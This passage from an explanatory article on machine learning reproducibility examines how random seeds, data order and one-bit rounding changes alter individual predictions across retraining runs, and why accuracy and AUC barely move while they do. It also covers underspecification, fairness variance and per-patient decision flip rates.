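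A hidden layer creates ridges because the weights of one layer multiply the weights of the next. The smallest example has two weights, $a$ and $b$, trained to make their product equal 1 by minimizing the loss $(ab-1)^2$. Gradient descent moves both weights to 1 if they start at 0.001, and to -1 if they start at -0.001. Both runs reach zero loss from nearly identical starting points, but their final weights are far apart.

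Even slow growth can make a tiny gap large if it persists. At 1% per step, a gap of 0.0000000005, about the size of the one-bit change, would reach 1 after some 2,150 steps. Summers and Dinneen's training runs lasted about 49,000 steps. This is only an illustration, because the curvature changes during training and the formula holds only while the gap is small.

### The "butterfly effect" experiments

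In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed all randomness from training and then introduced a single disturbance at a chosen step. They trained a network up to that step, copied it and changed the copy's weights slightly. Then they finished training both with the same minibatches and augmentation, using deterministic arithmetic. They confirmed that, without the disturbance, the two copies ended up identical.

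The disturbance was either random noise added to the weights or the update from one extra minibatch. Its size was set relative to the starting weights, so 0.01 means roughly 1% of the network's initial scale.

Instead of counting disagreements, they mainly measured the loss barrier between the two finished networks. Call the two sets of weights $\theta$ and $\theta'$. Mixing them in proportions $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ gives a new network on the straight line between them, and the barrier is the largest amount by which the training loss $\ell$ of such a mixture exceeds what the two ends would lead one to expect:

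$$\max_{0<\alpha<1}\;\big[\,\ell(\alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta') - \alpha\,\ell(\theta) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta')\,\big]$$

If both networks lie in the same valley, every mixture also has a low loss, and the barrier is near zero. If a ridge separates them, mixtures near the middle have a high loss. In the two-weight example, the loss is 0 at (1, 1) and (-1, -1) but 1 at their midpoint, (0, 0), so the barrier is 1.

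That example also shows a weakness of the measure, because the two solutions compute the same thing. This can happen in larger networks too, where swapping two units in a layer, together with all their connections, changes the weights but not the output. Kwok and colleagues therefore reordered the units of one network to match the other as closely as they could. The barriers remained just as high, and the networks' internal outputs differed more where barriers were higher. They conclude that the networks compute different things, though they can't rule out that a better reordering exists.

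The main test network was a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. At the start of training, a disturbance of 0.01% produced a large barrier, and so did changing a single weight, which was a smaller disturbance than the usual hardware noise. The same disturbances had much less effect after 125 steps (0.5% of training, or about a third of an epoch). Halfway through training, only disturbances of about 10% still produced a barrier.

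Some training settings reduced this early sensitivity. Most schedules begin with a warm-up, a period in which the learning rate rises from a very low value to its peak. Lengthening the warm-up from 2% to 20% of training lowered the barriers, and so did using a wider network with fewer layers and a similar number of weights. Making both changes lowered the barriers further but did not remove them. Adam, a popular optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, made training less stable.

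The paper's main text reports that minibatches four times as large made training more stable, but its appendix reports higher barriers for larger minibatches. The two parts are also inconsistent about weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training. These experiments don't settle the effect of either batch size or weight decay.

When Summers and Dinneen made every layer of the ResNet-14 eight times as wide, disagreement fell from 10.7% to 3.8%, though some of this drop may reflect the higher accuracy of wider networks. Changing one bit in the wide network still produced the full 3.8% disagreement.

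Kwok and colleagues found that pretraining kept two networks in the same valley but did not stop their weights from moving apart. They fine-tuned an image network on CIFAR-10 after training it on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Disturbances of up to 1% at the start of fine-tuning left barriers that rounded to zero. But the distance between the two finished networks was 39.4 after a disturbance of 0.001% and 40.4 after one of 1%.

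Language models did not follow this pattern. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT from three stages of its pretraining, the version with the most pretraining had the highest barriers on two of the five tasks. They saw the same tendency when they fine-tuned OLMo, a language model with a billion weights, on school mathematics problems. They suspect that long pretraining fits a model so closely to its original data that it becomes brittle, but they did not test this.

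### Does the gap grow exponentially?

Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance between the weights nor the barrier grew exponentially over training, although the formula for the gap suggests exponential growth, as in the weather models that gave the butterfly effect its name.

Kwok and colleagues' curves for small and large disturbances also nearly coincided. Under steady exponential growth, a gap that started a thousand times larger than another would stay about a thousand times larger until both had grown too big for the formula to apply. A brief initial burst of very fast growth, followed by a slower drift, would fit the curves better, but the researchers do not settle on a mechanism.

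Other researchers have looked for chaos in simpler settings. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) discusses the Lyapunov exponent, the exponential rate at which a tiny gap grows (if positive) or shrinks (if negative). At the learning rates where a network reached 90% accuracy in the fewest epochs, the exponent was positive for nearly all starting points. If this holds for larger networks, the settings that make training fast also make it sensitive to tiny differences.

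*Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025) describes a more extreme possibility, in which two outcomes of training have "riddled" basins. Any start that leads to one outcome then has starts arbitrarily close to it that lead to the other, so knowing the start to any finite precision would not be enough to predict the result. The paper shows that a small model of training meets the conditions for riddling. Runs near a certain chaotic state in that model are drawn towards it on average, but they can temporarily move away, and a run that moves far enough may end elsewhere. Of the rates measured over stretches of 32 steps, 28.9% were positive, meaning that the runs were moving away, compared with 0.7% over 512 steps. The same analysis is not feasible for full-size networks, so it is unknown whether their basins are riddled.

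### Early or late in training

The two sets of experiments seem to conflict on how long training stays sensitive to small differences. Summers and Dinneen trained models identically for some number of epochs, then let one source of randomness vary until the end. When they waited 50 of the 500 epochs, the accuracy of the finished models still varied almost as much as when the randomness began at the start, and the variation declined only gradually as they waited longer. In the experiments of Kwok and colleagues, most of the sensitivity was gone after a third of an epoch.

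Part of the explanation is that the disturbances were different. Summers and Dinneen's runs had another 450 epochs of different shuffles or augmentation after the first 50, whereas Kwok and colleagues nudged the weights once and then kept everything identical. When Kwok and colleagues let the randomness continue, the barriers were at least as high as after a single nudge. But they also cite earlier experiments in which runs with continuing randomness ended in the same valley if they had shared the first few epochs, so the type of disturbance can't account for the whole difference.

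The outcome measure probably matters more. Checking for a barrier shows whether two networks ended in different valleys, but two networks in the same valley can still be different models. For example, the pretrained image networks are far apart in weights but have no barrier between them. Kwok and colleagues note that networks without a barrier can make different predictions on individual cases. So a late disturbance may leave no barrier and still change which test pictures a model gets right, and then accuracy would continue to vary from run to run.

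Disturbances late in training probably cause less disagreement than early ones. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) compared snapshots from a single training run and found that their predictions were much more alike than those of networks with different initial weights. Models sampled from the weight space around a finished network also made predictions similar to that network's.

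Jordan multiplied one randomly chosen weight by 1.001 at different points in training, which he calls "poking" the network, and compared the result with an undisturbed run from the same seed. The earlier the poke, the more predictions changed. Summers and Dinneen report only how much accuracy varied when randomness began late, so their result doesn't show how many individual predictions would still change after 50 shared epochs.

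### Initial weights or data order?

Researchers have long argued about which source of randomness matters most, and their experiments give different answers. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 five times under each of several conditions. On a CPU, with nothing fixed, pairs of runs disagreed on 7.96% of the test images. Disagreement fell to 5.74% when the runs shared initial weights, but was 7.87% when they shared only data order and augmentation. The corresponding figures on a GPU were similar, at 5.85% and 7.73%. Judging from these figures, data order matters very little compared with initial weights.

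According to Jordan's summary of the dispute, Fort and colleagues also found that data order had less effect than initial weights, in experiments with a learning rate below the best one. Jordan cites Bouthillier and colleagues for the opposite ranking, but across their five tasks the two sources had about the same effect overall. They also measured the spread in performance, not disagreement between predictions.

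Sources of randomness can be ranked by how much variation they cause only if training doesn't fully amplify every disturbance. If training amplifies them all fully, any one source alone produces as much variation as all of them together. Jordan's replication of Summers and Dinneen shows one way amplification can be incomplete. He gave initial weights, data order and augmentation separate seeds, varied them one at a time or all together, and trained a small image network 4,000 times on CIFAR-10 for each combination.

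When training lasted one epoch, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.33 points with all three sources of randomness varying, and 25% to 40% lower with only one varying. After four epochs it was 0.45 points with all three varying and 0.38 with only the initial weights varying. After 64 epochs the figures were 0.160 and 0.158, a difference too small to distinguish from chance even with 4,000 runs. From about 32 epochs onwards, varying one source changed accuracy about as much as varying all three.

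The poked networks showed the same pattern. After short training runs, a poke changed about 7% of predictions, while using a different seed changed about 8.5%. After 128 epochs, a poke changed 5.14% and a different seed changed 5.19%. Changing only the first minibatch, or the numerical precision of the first step, had a similar effect.

Jordan multiplied a weight by 1.001, which moves it more than 10,000 times as far as a one-bit change does. His experiment therefore doesn't show how long a network needs to amplify a one-bit change. But it confirms the main finding and shows that amplification takes time. In a short run, the source of the randomness still matters because the two runs have not yet fully diverged.

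Jordan's result may account for some of the conflicting findings, but not for those of Bhojanapalli and colleagues. They trained for 450 epochs, far longer than his runs needed, and still saw a difference between the sources of variation. Rounding alone produced about half of the total disagreement in their runs, whereas Summers and Dinneen found that it produced nearly all.

One possible reason is the length of the warm-up. Bhojanapalli and colleagues raised the learning rate over 15 epochs, and Summers and Dinneen over only three. A longer warm-up made Kwok and colleagues' networks less sensitive at the start of training, so it may have kept Bhojanapalli and colleagues' runs with the same initial weights closer together. The two experiments also differed in batch size, peak learning rate and weight decay, which could be reasons too.

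In fine-tuning, data order and initial weights usually contribute about equally to the variance, as Dodge and colleagues found. On their sentence-matching task, the standard deviation of performance was 0.058 or 0.059 when only one seed varied, and 0.061 when both did. If the two sources were independent, the combined figure would be about 0.083. *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2024) covers more models and datasets, and reports that the importance of each source in fine-tuning depends on the model and dataset.

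*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) compared models trained with different initial weights and with different data orders. Neither affected accuracy on data like the training set, but both changed how the models handled data unlike it, and the two effects were again about the same size.

When a language model is pretrained from scratch, data order may matter slightly more than the initial weights. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used language models with 160 million weights, in which the seeds for initial weights and data order had been varied separately. It tracked which kinds of text contributed most to learning at each stage. The overall pattern was similar whichever seed changed, with somewhat larger deviations when data order varied. The comparison used only a handful of seeds, and it measured the influence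 of the training text, not the models' predictions.

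## Why accuracy and AUC barely move when individual predictions do

In Summers and Dinneen's ImageNet experiment, two runs gave different predictions for 20.7% of the test images, but the standard deviation of accuracy across runs was only 0.10 percentage points. Retraining turns right answers into wrong ones about as often as the reverse, and accuracy changes only by the difference. AUC behaves similarly. Simple arithmetic shows how large this difference is likely to be and when it stops being small.

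### Accuracy: gains and losses cancel

Suppose we train the same network thousands of times and test every run on the same $n$ cases. Every run gets the easy cases right, while other cases are right in some runs and wrong in others. Let $e_i$ be the share of runs that get case $i$ wrong. A single run then gets case $i$ wrong with probability $e_i$. If we score an error as 1 and a correct prediction as 0, the variance of that score is $e_i(1-e_i)$. This variance is zero when every run gets the case right and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half of the runs get it wrong.

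A run's error rate is its number of wrong answers divided by $n$. Suppose the tosses are independent, so that a mistake on one case gives no hint about the run's other answers. Their variances then add, and

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{accuracy}) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i(1-e_i)$$

When there are only two possible answers, two runs disagree on case $i$ if exactly one of them is wrong. That happens with probability $2e_i(1-e_i)$, so the expected disagreement is

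$$D = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i(1-e_i)$$

Both formulas contain the same sum, so the variance of accuracy is $D/2n$, where $D$ is the disagreement and $n$ is the number of cases. Since $D$ is an average over cases, it does not depend on how many there are, and the variance of accuracy shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

Suppose every run gets 9,000 of 10,000 test cases right and has an independent 50% chance of getting each of the other 1,000 right. A run then makes about 500 mistakes, an error rate of 5%. The variance of the number of mistakes is 1,000 × 0.25 = 250, so the standard deviation is about 16 mistakes, or 0.16 percentage points of accuracy. Yet two runs disagree on about 500 cases.

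Monday's run is right and Tuesday's is wrong on roughly 250 of those 500 cases, and the reverse is true on the other 250. Accuracy changes only by the difference between these two counts. Each disagreement is equally likely to favour either run, so the difference behaves like the gap between heads and tails in 500 coin tosses, which is typically about 20. If the runs split 260 to 240, for example, their accuracies would differ by 0.2 points, although 500 patients would get a different answer.

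Changes in individual predictions tend to cancel out in accuracy even when a case is not equally likely to be right or wrong. If 10% of runs get a case wrong, the chance that only the first of two runs misses it is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%, and the chance that only the second misses it is the same. Both runs come from the same procedure, so neither is more likely to get a given case right.

If the mix of easy and hard cases stays the same, a larger test set leaves the disagreement between runs at 5%, but the standard deviation of accuracy falls from 1.6 percentage points with 100 cases to 0.16 with 10,000 and 0.016 with a million. Accuracy therefore becomes steadier even though each patient's prediction varies as much as before.

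With more than two classes, runs can also disagree by making different mistakes on the same case. If errors are independent, the standard deviation of accuracy is then at most $\sqrt{D/2n}$. For a disagreement of 20.7% on ImageNet's 50,000 test images, this bound is 0.14 percentage points, and the measured standard deviation is 0.10.

*Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) compares two models' boundaries between classes to borders on a map. Each model's accuracy depends on how many cases lie on the wrong side of its border, while disagreement between the models depends on the area between the two borders. If the borders cross repeatedly, the models can be equally accurate even when that area is large.

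The small net difference depends on errors on different cases being independent. Suppose instead that all 1,000 hard cases are X-rays from one portable scanner, and that each run either learns to read that scanner's images or doesn't, with even odds. Half of the runs still get each of these cases wrong, and the expected disagreement is still 5%. But each run is now either 100% or 90% accurate, and the standard deviation of accuracy is 5 points instead of 0.16. A standard deviation far above the formula's value therefore suggests that errors on different cases are correlated.

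### AUC: a proportion over pairs

AUC counts pairs of cases. With $m$ positive and $n$ negative cases there are $m \times n$ pairs, and, ignoring ties,

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j]$$

AUC averages a term over all pairs of one positive and one negative case. The term is 1 if positive case $i$ scores higher than negative case $j$, and 0 otherwise. Zech and colleagues compare estimating AUC to estimating the bias of a coin from many tosses. With enough pairs, the proportion ordered correctly hardly changes between runs, even if many individual pairs switch order.

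Some changes in individual predictions leave AUC unchanged. In the earlier example with four patients, the two who had pneumonia scored 0.9 and 0.4, and the AUC was 0.75. If the next run swapped their scores, one patient's predicted risk would fall from 90% to 40%, but the AUC would still be 0.75 because the list of scores for sick patients would be the same.

A toy model shows how much movement a steady AUC can hide. Let the score of a case in a given run be

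$$s = d\,y + c + r$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one, and $d$ is the class effect, the difference between the two groups' average scores. The case effect $c$ represents the traits of a patient that raise or lower the score by the same amount in every run. The run noise $r$ is drawn again for every case in every run. Both $c$ and $r$ are normally distributed around zero, and their variances add up to 1.

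Now pick one positive and one negative case. The difference between their scores is normal with mean $d$ and variance 2, so the positive case scores higher with probability

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. A class effect of 1.19 gives $\Phi(0.84)$, or 0.80. Only the total variance enters the formula. It makes no difference to the AUC whether the scores spread out because patients differ or because runs do.

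How the variance is divided makes a large difference to the patients, and the table shows four ways of dividing it. Disagreement is measured at a threshold halfway between the two groups, where every run is 72% accurate. For patients who rank exactly in the middle of their own class in one run, the fourth column gives the range of ranks that contains 90% of them in another run.

| Variance from case / from run | AUC of any run | Disagreement | Rank in another run (percentile within class) | AUC after averaging very many runs |
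|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 / 0 | 0.80 | 0% | 50th | 0.80 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.80 | 12% | 24th to 76th | 0.81 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.80 | 27% | 8th to 92nd | 0.88 |
| 0 / 1.0 | 0.80 | 40% | 5th to 95th | 1.00 |

Even when run noise is a tenth of the variance, a patient in the middle of the class can easily move a quarter of the way up or down the list. In the last row, the only part of a patient's score that stays the same between runs is the part determined by their true class. This is unrealistic, but the AUC is the same as that of a network with no run noise.

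The AUC is exactly 0.80 only with an unlimited number of cases. On a real test set, it varies slightly from run to run. If case and run contribute equally, and the test set has 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives, the standard deviation of AUC between runs is about 0.003.

The last column shows that run noise does have a cost, one that does not appear as a difference between runs. Averaging a case's scores over many runs removes the noise and keeps the case effect, so the classes overlap less. Medical statisticians know the problem from laboratory tests that give a different reading each time. Rosner, Tworoger and Qiu (2015), in *Correcting AUC for Measurement Error*, review formulas for the AUC that a test would have without its measurement error. In the simplest one, with $\theta^2$ for the ratio of noise variance to true variance,

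$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{true}} = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{obs}})\sqrt{1+\theta^2}\right)$$

With an observed AUC of 0.80 and equal variances ($\theta^2 = 1$), the average of the runs would have an AUC of 0.88, as in the table. So AUC can stay at 0.80 from run to run even though every run does worse than their average would.

The toy model simplifies the Roe and Metz model, which imaging researchers use for human readers. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters for simulating multireader multicase confidence-of-disease rating* describes a rating in that model as the sum of effects for the patient's true state, the reader, the case and their combinations. The Roe and Metz model also lets a reader's ratings run high or low for all diseased patients or for all healthy ones, which the toy model does not. If some training runs separate the two classes more than others do, their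 AUCs will differ however many cases the test set contains, and the toy model will miss that difference. Whether real runs differ in this way has to be measured.

### Jordan's 60,000 runs

Jordan measured how much accuracy varies between runs by training a 9-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 0, 4, 16 or 64 epochs, with 60,000 runs for each duration. After 64 epochs, the networks averaged 94.42% on the 10,000 test images, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points. The best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart, and some runs exceeded 95%.

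To test whether a lucky seed gives a better network, Jordan split the test pictures into two halves of 5,000. If some networks were better, those that did well on one half should also do well on the other. After 64 epochs, there was almost no relationship between the two. The top quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, and the best run on the first half was not even above average on the second. A laboratory that retrained until it got a network with 95% accuracy would classify about 60 more test pictures correctly than usual, but could expect no improvement on new ones.

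He then checked whether errors on different test images were independent. The networks classified one image correctly in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%. If the two were independent, both would be correct in 21.97% of runs, and the observed figure was 21.83%. Of the roughly 50 million possible pairs of test images, only five departed from independence by more than two percentage points, and the images in those pairs looked alike. With the measured values of $e_i$, the variance formula gives a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, close to the 0.149 he observed.

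The small gap between those two numbers contains the information about real differences in quality. Jordan distinguishes test-set variance, the variance of accuracy on one fixed set of cases, from distribution-wise variance, the variance of accuracy over all the cases that the test set came from. Nobody can measure the second directly, because that would take unlimited test data, but he proved that the following expression estimates it without bias:

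$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\mathrm{Var}(\text{test accuracy}) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i(1-e_i)\right)$$

The bracket subtracts the variance that independent coin flips would produce from the variance observed across runs. The remainder comes from the covariance between cases, meaning errors that rise and fall together. A run that is better overall tends to get many cases right at once, which makes the covariance positive. In the first example, with 1,000 coin flips, the two terms are equal and the estimate is zero. In the scanner example, the subtraction removes almost nothing, and the estimate is 5 points, which is how much those runs really differ.

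For the 64-epoch networks, the estimated standard deviation over the distribution was 0.033 points, which makes the variance about a twentieth of the variance on the test set. Jordan got a similar result from 1,000 ResNet-18 runs on ImageNet, where the standard deviation was 0.118 points on the test set and an estimated 0.034 points over the distribution.

He concludes that the variance is "harmless" on ordinary data because every network performs almost equally well. That fairly describes the error rate but not individual predictions, since even his longest-trained networks disagreed on about 5% of the test pictures.

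### Calibration and the link between error and disagreement

So far, the values of $e_i$ have come from measurement. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that the share of cases on which two runs disagree roughly equals the error rate of either run, which constrains the overall size of these values.

Two networks that are each wrong on 5% of cases could disagree on none of them, if they make identical mistakes, or on as many as 10%, if their mistakes don't overlap. Nakkiran and Bansal noticed in 2020 that networks trained on separate datasets disagree about as often as each one is wrong, which in this example would be 5% of cases. Jiang and colleagues found almost the same for networks trained on a single dataset with different seeds. This surprised them, because networks that have seen the same examples would be expected to agree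 more. When they trained ResNet-18 networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and varied only the initial weights, the average error was 33.7% and the disagreement 30.7%. When they varied only the data order, the figures were 33.5% and 30.2%. Across their experiments with a shared dataset, the error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement.

In the example with 9,000 easy cases and 1,000 coin flips, the disagreement rate equals the error rate by construction, since both are 5%. In real data, Nakkiran and Bansal found many cases on which runs disagree more often than they err and many on which they err more often than they disagree, but the two groups happen to balance.

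Jiang and colleagues use calibration to explain why two runs disagree with each other as often as one run is wrong. A collection of runs is calibrated if, among the cases that 30% of runs call positive, 30% really are positive, and likewise for every other percentage. In 100 cases from that 30% group, two randomly chosen runs disagree on an average of 42, because they disagree on each one with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7. A single run also makes an average of 42 mistakes. It has a 70% chance of getting each of the 30 positive cases wrong, which gives 21 expected mistakes, and a 30% chance of getting each of the 70 negative cases wrong, which gives another 21. The two rates match only over the whole group, since runs disagree 42% of the time on both kinds of case but err 70% of the time on the positive ones and 30% on the negative ones. The same calculation works for any other percentage.

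Jordan used this property to calculate how much test accuracy must vary. In the group above, the variance of a single case is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, exactly half of the 42% error rate. That ratio holds for every group, so for a calibrated training procedure with two classes and an average error rate err, the expected variance on a test set of size $n$ is

$$\frac{\mathrm{err}}{2n} + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\mathrm{Var}_{\text{distribution}}$$

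If the distribution-wise variance is small, only the first term matters. The coin-flip example fits, since the square root of 0.05/20,000 gives a standard deviation of 0.16 points. Similarly, a hospital whose yes-or-no model is wrong on 10% of 1,000 test X-rays could expect its accuracy to vary across retrainings with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, and it could estimate this from one trained model.

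Jordan tested the formula on 511 yes-or-no tasks, made by sorting the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in every possible way. Its predictions explained nearly all of the differences between tasks in how much accuracy varied ($R^2$ = 0.996). The textbook formula, $\mathrm{err}(1-\mathrm{err})/n$, had a mean squared error about 70 times as large. When the error rate is small, it gives almost twice as much variance as the formula Jordan tested. The textbook formula assumes a new set of test cases each time, but retraining keeps the same cases, and easy cases remain easy from run to run.

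With more than two classes, Jordan could prove only a lower bound on the variance, $\mathrm{err}/(nk)$ for $k$ classes. For his CIFAR-10 networks, that means a standard deviation of at least 0.07 points, about half of what he measured. The bound still implies that calibrated networks that make any errors must vary in accuracy from run to run on a finite test set.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust the calibration assumption. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, simplified the proof and argued that it explains less than it seems to. Checking that a collection of networks is calibrated on new data requires the correct answers for those data, and anyone who has the answers can measure the error directly. Anyone without them has to assume that calibration carries over from familiar data. Kirsch and Gal tested this assumption with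 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They found that calibration worsened as disagreement increased, even on ordinary test pictures, and was markedly worse on a dataset that mixed in pictures from another source. Jiang and colleagues accept that the check is circular and list this among their caveats. They also cannot explain why two networks are enough to estimate the error when collections of two are badly calibrated.

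This criticism weakens the explanation more than the empirical pattern. Kirsch and Gal themselves found that error rose almost linearly with disagreement. But the two are not always equal. In the ImageNet runs of Zhuang and colleagues, networks were wrong on 23.4% of pictures but disagreed on only 14.9%, so they must have shared many of their mistakes. The error rate is a useful first guess at how many predictions retraining will change, but it can be well off.

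### When the totals do move

Accuracy varies more from run to run when some runs are better than others across many cases at once, as in the scanner example. Stopping training early has this effect. After four epochs, the test accuracy of Jordan's networks had a standard deviation of 0.56 points. It would have been 0.22 if errors were independent, and the estimated standard deviation of accuracy over the whole data distribution was 0.52. At that stage, a run that does well on one half of the test pictures tends to do well on the other, so some seeds do produce better networks. With further training, the weaker networks catch up.

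A learning rate that is too high can bring back real differences between runs. Jordan trained 1,000 networks at each of several learning rates, and average accuracy was highest at 0.5. Doubling that rate raised the test-set standard deviation only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated distribution-wise variance became five times as large. He conjectures that the best learning rate is generally the largest one that doesn't cause real differences between runs.

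Fine-tuning language models gives less predictable results. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing.

| Model | Standard deviation on the test set (points) | Estimated distribution-wise standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-large | 2.24 | 2.08 |

The right-hand column shows that BERT-base's variation comes mostly from the small test set, while fine-tuning BERT-large produces some networks that are truly better than others. The middle column alone makes both models look unstable. Dodge and colleagues had improved their results by fine-tuning BERT-large many times and keeping the best run. This makes sense for BERT-large, but for BERT-base it would mostly select for luck, since the 15% of seeds that did best on the validation data were only 0.09 points above average on the test data. Jordan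 does not try to explain why the larger model is so much less stable.

The Greek-language model of Kirouane and Petrocheilos probably behaves like BERT-large. They found that the variation between training runs was about twice as large as the error bar usually attached to a benchmark score, which reflects only the limited number of questions. Independent errors cannot produce that much variation, because their variance is at most equal to the variance from drawing new questions, and equals it only if every question is equally hard. So the runs must have differed in overall ability, though with three runs the size of the difference is very uncertain.

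Test data that differ from the training data have a similar effect, and this exception is probably the most important in practice, because models rarely meet data exactly like their training data. Jordan tested his 1,000 ImageNet networks, which had been trained on photographs, on several other collections. On a new set of photographs gathered to resemble the original, the estimated distribution-wise standard deviation was 0.071 points. On three sets that differed from the training pictures, including one of sketches, it was between 0.179 and 0.257. The variance on sketches was 58 times that on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Among 50 such networks, one would expect to find two whose accuracy on sketches differs by more than a point, although their ordinary test scores would barely differ.

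Jordan leaves the reason open, but D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) offer a plausible one in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on ordinary test data. One network may learn to recognise zebras by their stripes and another by their outline. Both methods work on photographs, so nothing in training favours either, and the random seed determines which one a network learns. On rough outline drawings, the network that relies on stripes fails on many pictures at once, so its errors are no longer independent and accuracy varies between runs.

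D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the seed, confirmed that these performed similarly on ordinary data, and then applied "stress tests", such as scoring subgroups separately or using data from a different source. They found underspecification in every area. Retraining reveals it because the runs perform differently on the stress tests. Retraining would not reveal a fault in the training data themselves, such as the surgical ink that doctors draw around suspicious skin lesions. The ink predicts cancer well in the training pictures, so all the runs are likely to rely on it and fail together where it is absent.

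An aggregate can also be unstable because of what it measures. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) concerns certified robustness, roughly the share of inputs for which a program can prove that no small alteration would change the network's answer. Over ten seeds, its standard deviation was 28.8% and the gap between best and worst was 83%. The paper compares these with 0.1% and 0.5% for the accuracy of ImageNet networks over 50 seeds. It also repeated Jordan's split test, in which accuracy on one part of the test data had a correlation of 3.1% with accuracy on the other. For certified robustness, the correlation was 96.3% on one dataset and 45.5% on another. Many inputs evidently gain or lose their proofs together, and some seeds produce much more robust networks than others.

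Metrics for small groups vary more between runs, even if errors are independent, because there are too few cases for gains and losses to cancel. If one in ten predictions is a coin flip, accuracy for a group of 100 has a standard deviation of 1.6 points, ten times that of the 10,000-case test set. For AUC, the size of the smaller class matters most, because each positive case is paired with every negative one, so a single positive patient who drops in the ranking can put many pairs in the wrong order. In the toy model with equal variances, AUC has a standard deviation between runs of about 0.023 for a test set of 50 positives and 9,950 negatives, some seven times the figure for an even split of the same 10,000 cases. In the chest X-ray runs of Zech and colleagues, AUC varied most for hernia, which had only 42 positive test cases.

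Predictions for a small group may also be less stable to begin with. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained small networks 50 times to predict people's income bracket. Overall performance hardly changed from run to run when measured by F1, which combines the share of positive cases that a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. Fairness varied widely when measured by "average odds", the average gap between men and women in true and false positive rates. Women with high incomes were the smallest group in the data, and the share of them whose predictions changed during training was almost twice as large as in any other group.

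Data order was the dominant source of randomness in this experiment, unlike in most of the earlier ones. Fairness scores during training correlated at 0.94 between runs that shared a data order but started from different weights, and at 0.04 between runs that shared starting weights but not the order. The most recent batches had the strongest effect. When Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 snapshots from different runs and continued training them all on the same batches, the fairness scores converged within about one epoch. The scores also varied as much from one epoch to the next within a single run as between separate runs, so a network's measured fairness depended partly on which epoch came last.

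## How to measure change in individual predictions

To measure how much retraining changes individual predictions, researchers start with a table of predictions that has one row for each case and one column for each training run. Accuracy and AUC each summarise one column, while measures of individual change compare the predictions within each row. These measures don't require the correct answers, so a hospital could compute them for X-rays that nobody has diagnosed yet.

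In this small example, four runs of one configuration score four patients.

| Patient | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

With a threshold of 0.5, runs 1 and 3 classify patient B as positive, and runs 2 and 4 classify B as negative. Each of the other three patients gets the same classification from every run.

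### Counting changed answers

Disagreement compares two columns. Runs 1 and 2 disagree about one patient in four, or 25%, while runs 1 and 3 agree about everyone. With $R$ runs and $n$ cases, the usual summary averages over all pairs of runs:

$$D = \frac{2}{R(R-1)} \sum_{r<s} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[d_{ir} \neq d_{is}]$$

Here $d_{ir}$ is the yes-or-no answer for case $i$ in run $r$. In the example, four of the six pairs of runs disagree about patient B, so the average disagreement is about 17%. Some papers report churn as a count instead of a share, but a count is hard to interpret without the size of the test set.

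An average over all patients does not show that B accounts for all of the disagreement. For this, Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, propose the empirical decision flip rate (eDFR), the share of pairs of runs that give one particular patient different answers. If $k$ of the $R$ runs classify the patient as positive,

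$$\mathrm{eDFR} = \frac{2k(R-k)}{R(R-1)}$$

For B this is 8/12, or 0.67, and for the others it is zero. The four values again average 17%, because adding up the table by rows or by columns counts the same changes.

A flip rate of 0.5 is about the highest possible over many runs. If half of all runs classify a patient as positive, two new runs have a 50% chance of disagreeing about that patient. The measured rate can be higher with few runs, up to 1 with two runs and 0.67 with four, but with 100 runs the maximum is 0.505.

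Patient C's score rose from 0.12 to 0.48 between the first two runs, but C's flip rate is zero because every score stayed below the threshold. If C's highest score had been 0.51, the flip rate would have been 0.5.

### Measuring how far the scores move

The standard deviation of a patient's scores over the runs does not depend on a threshold:

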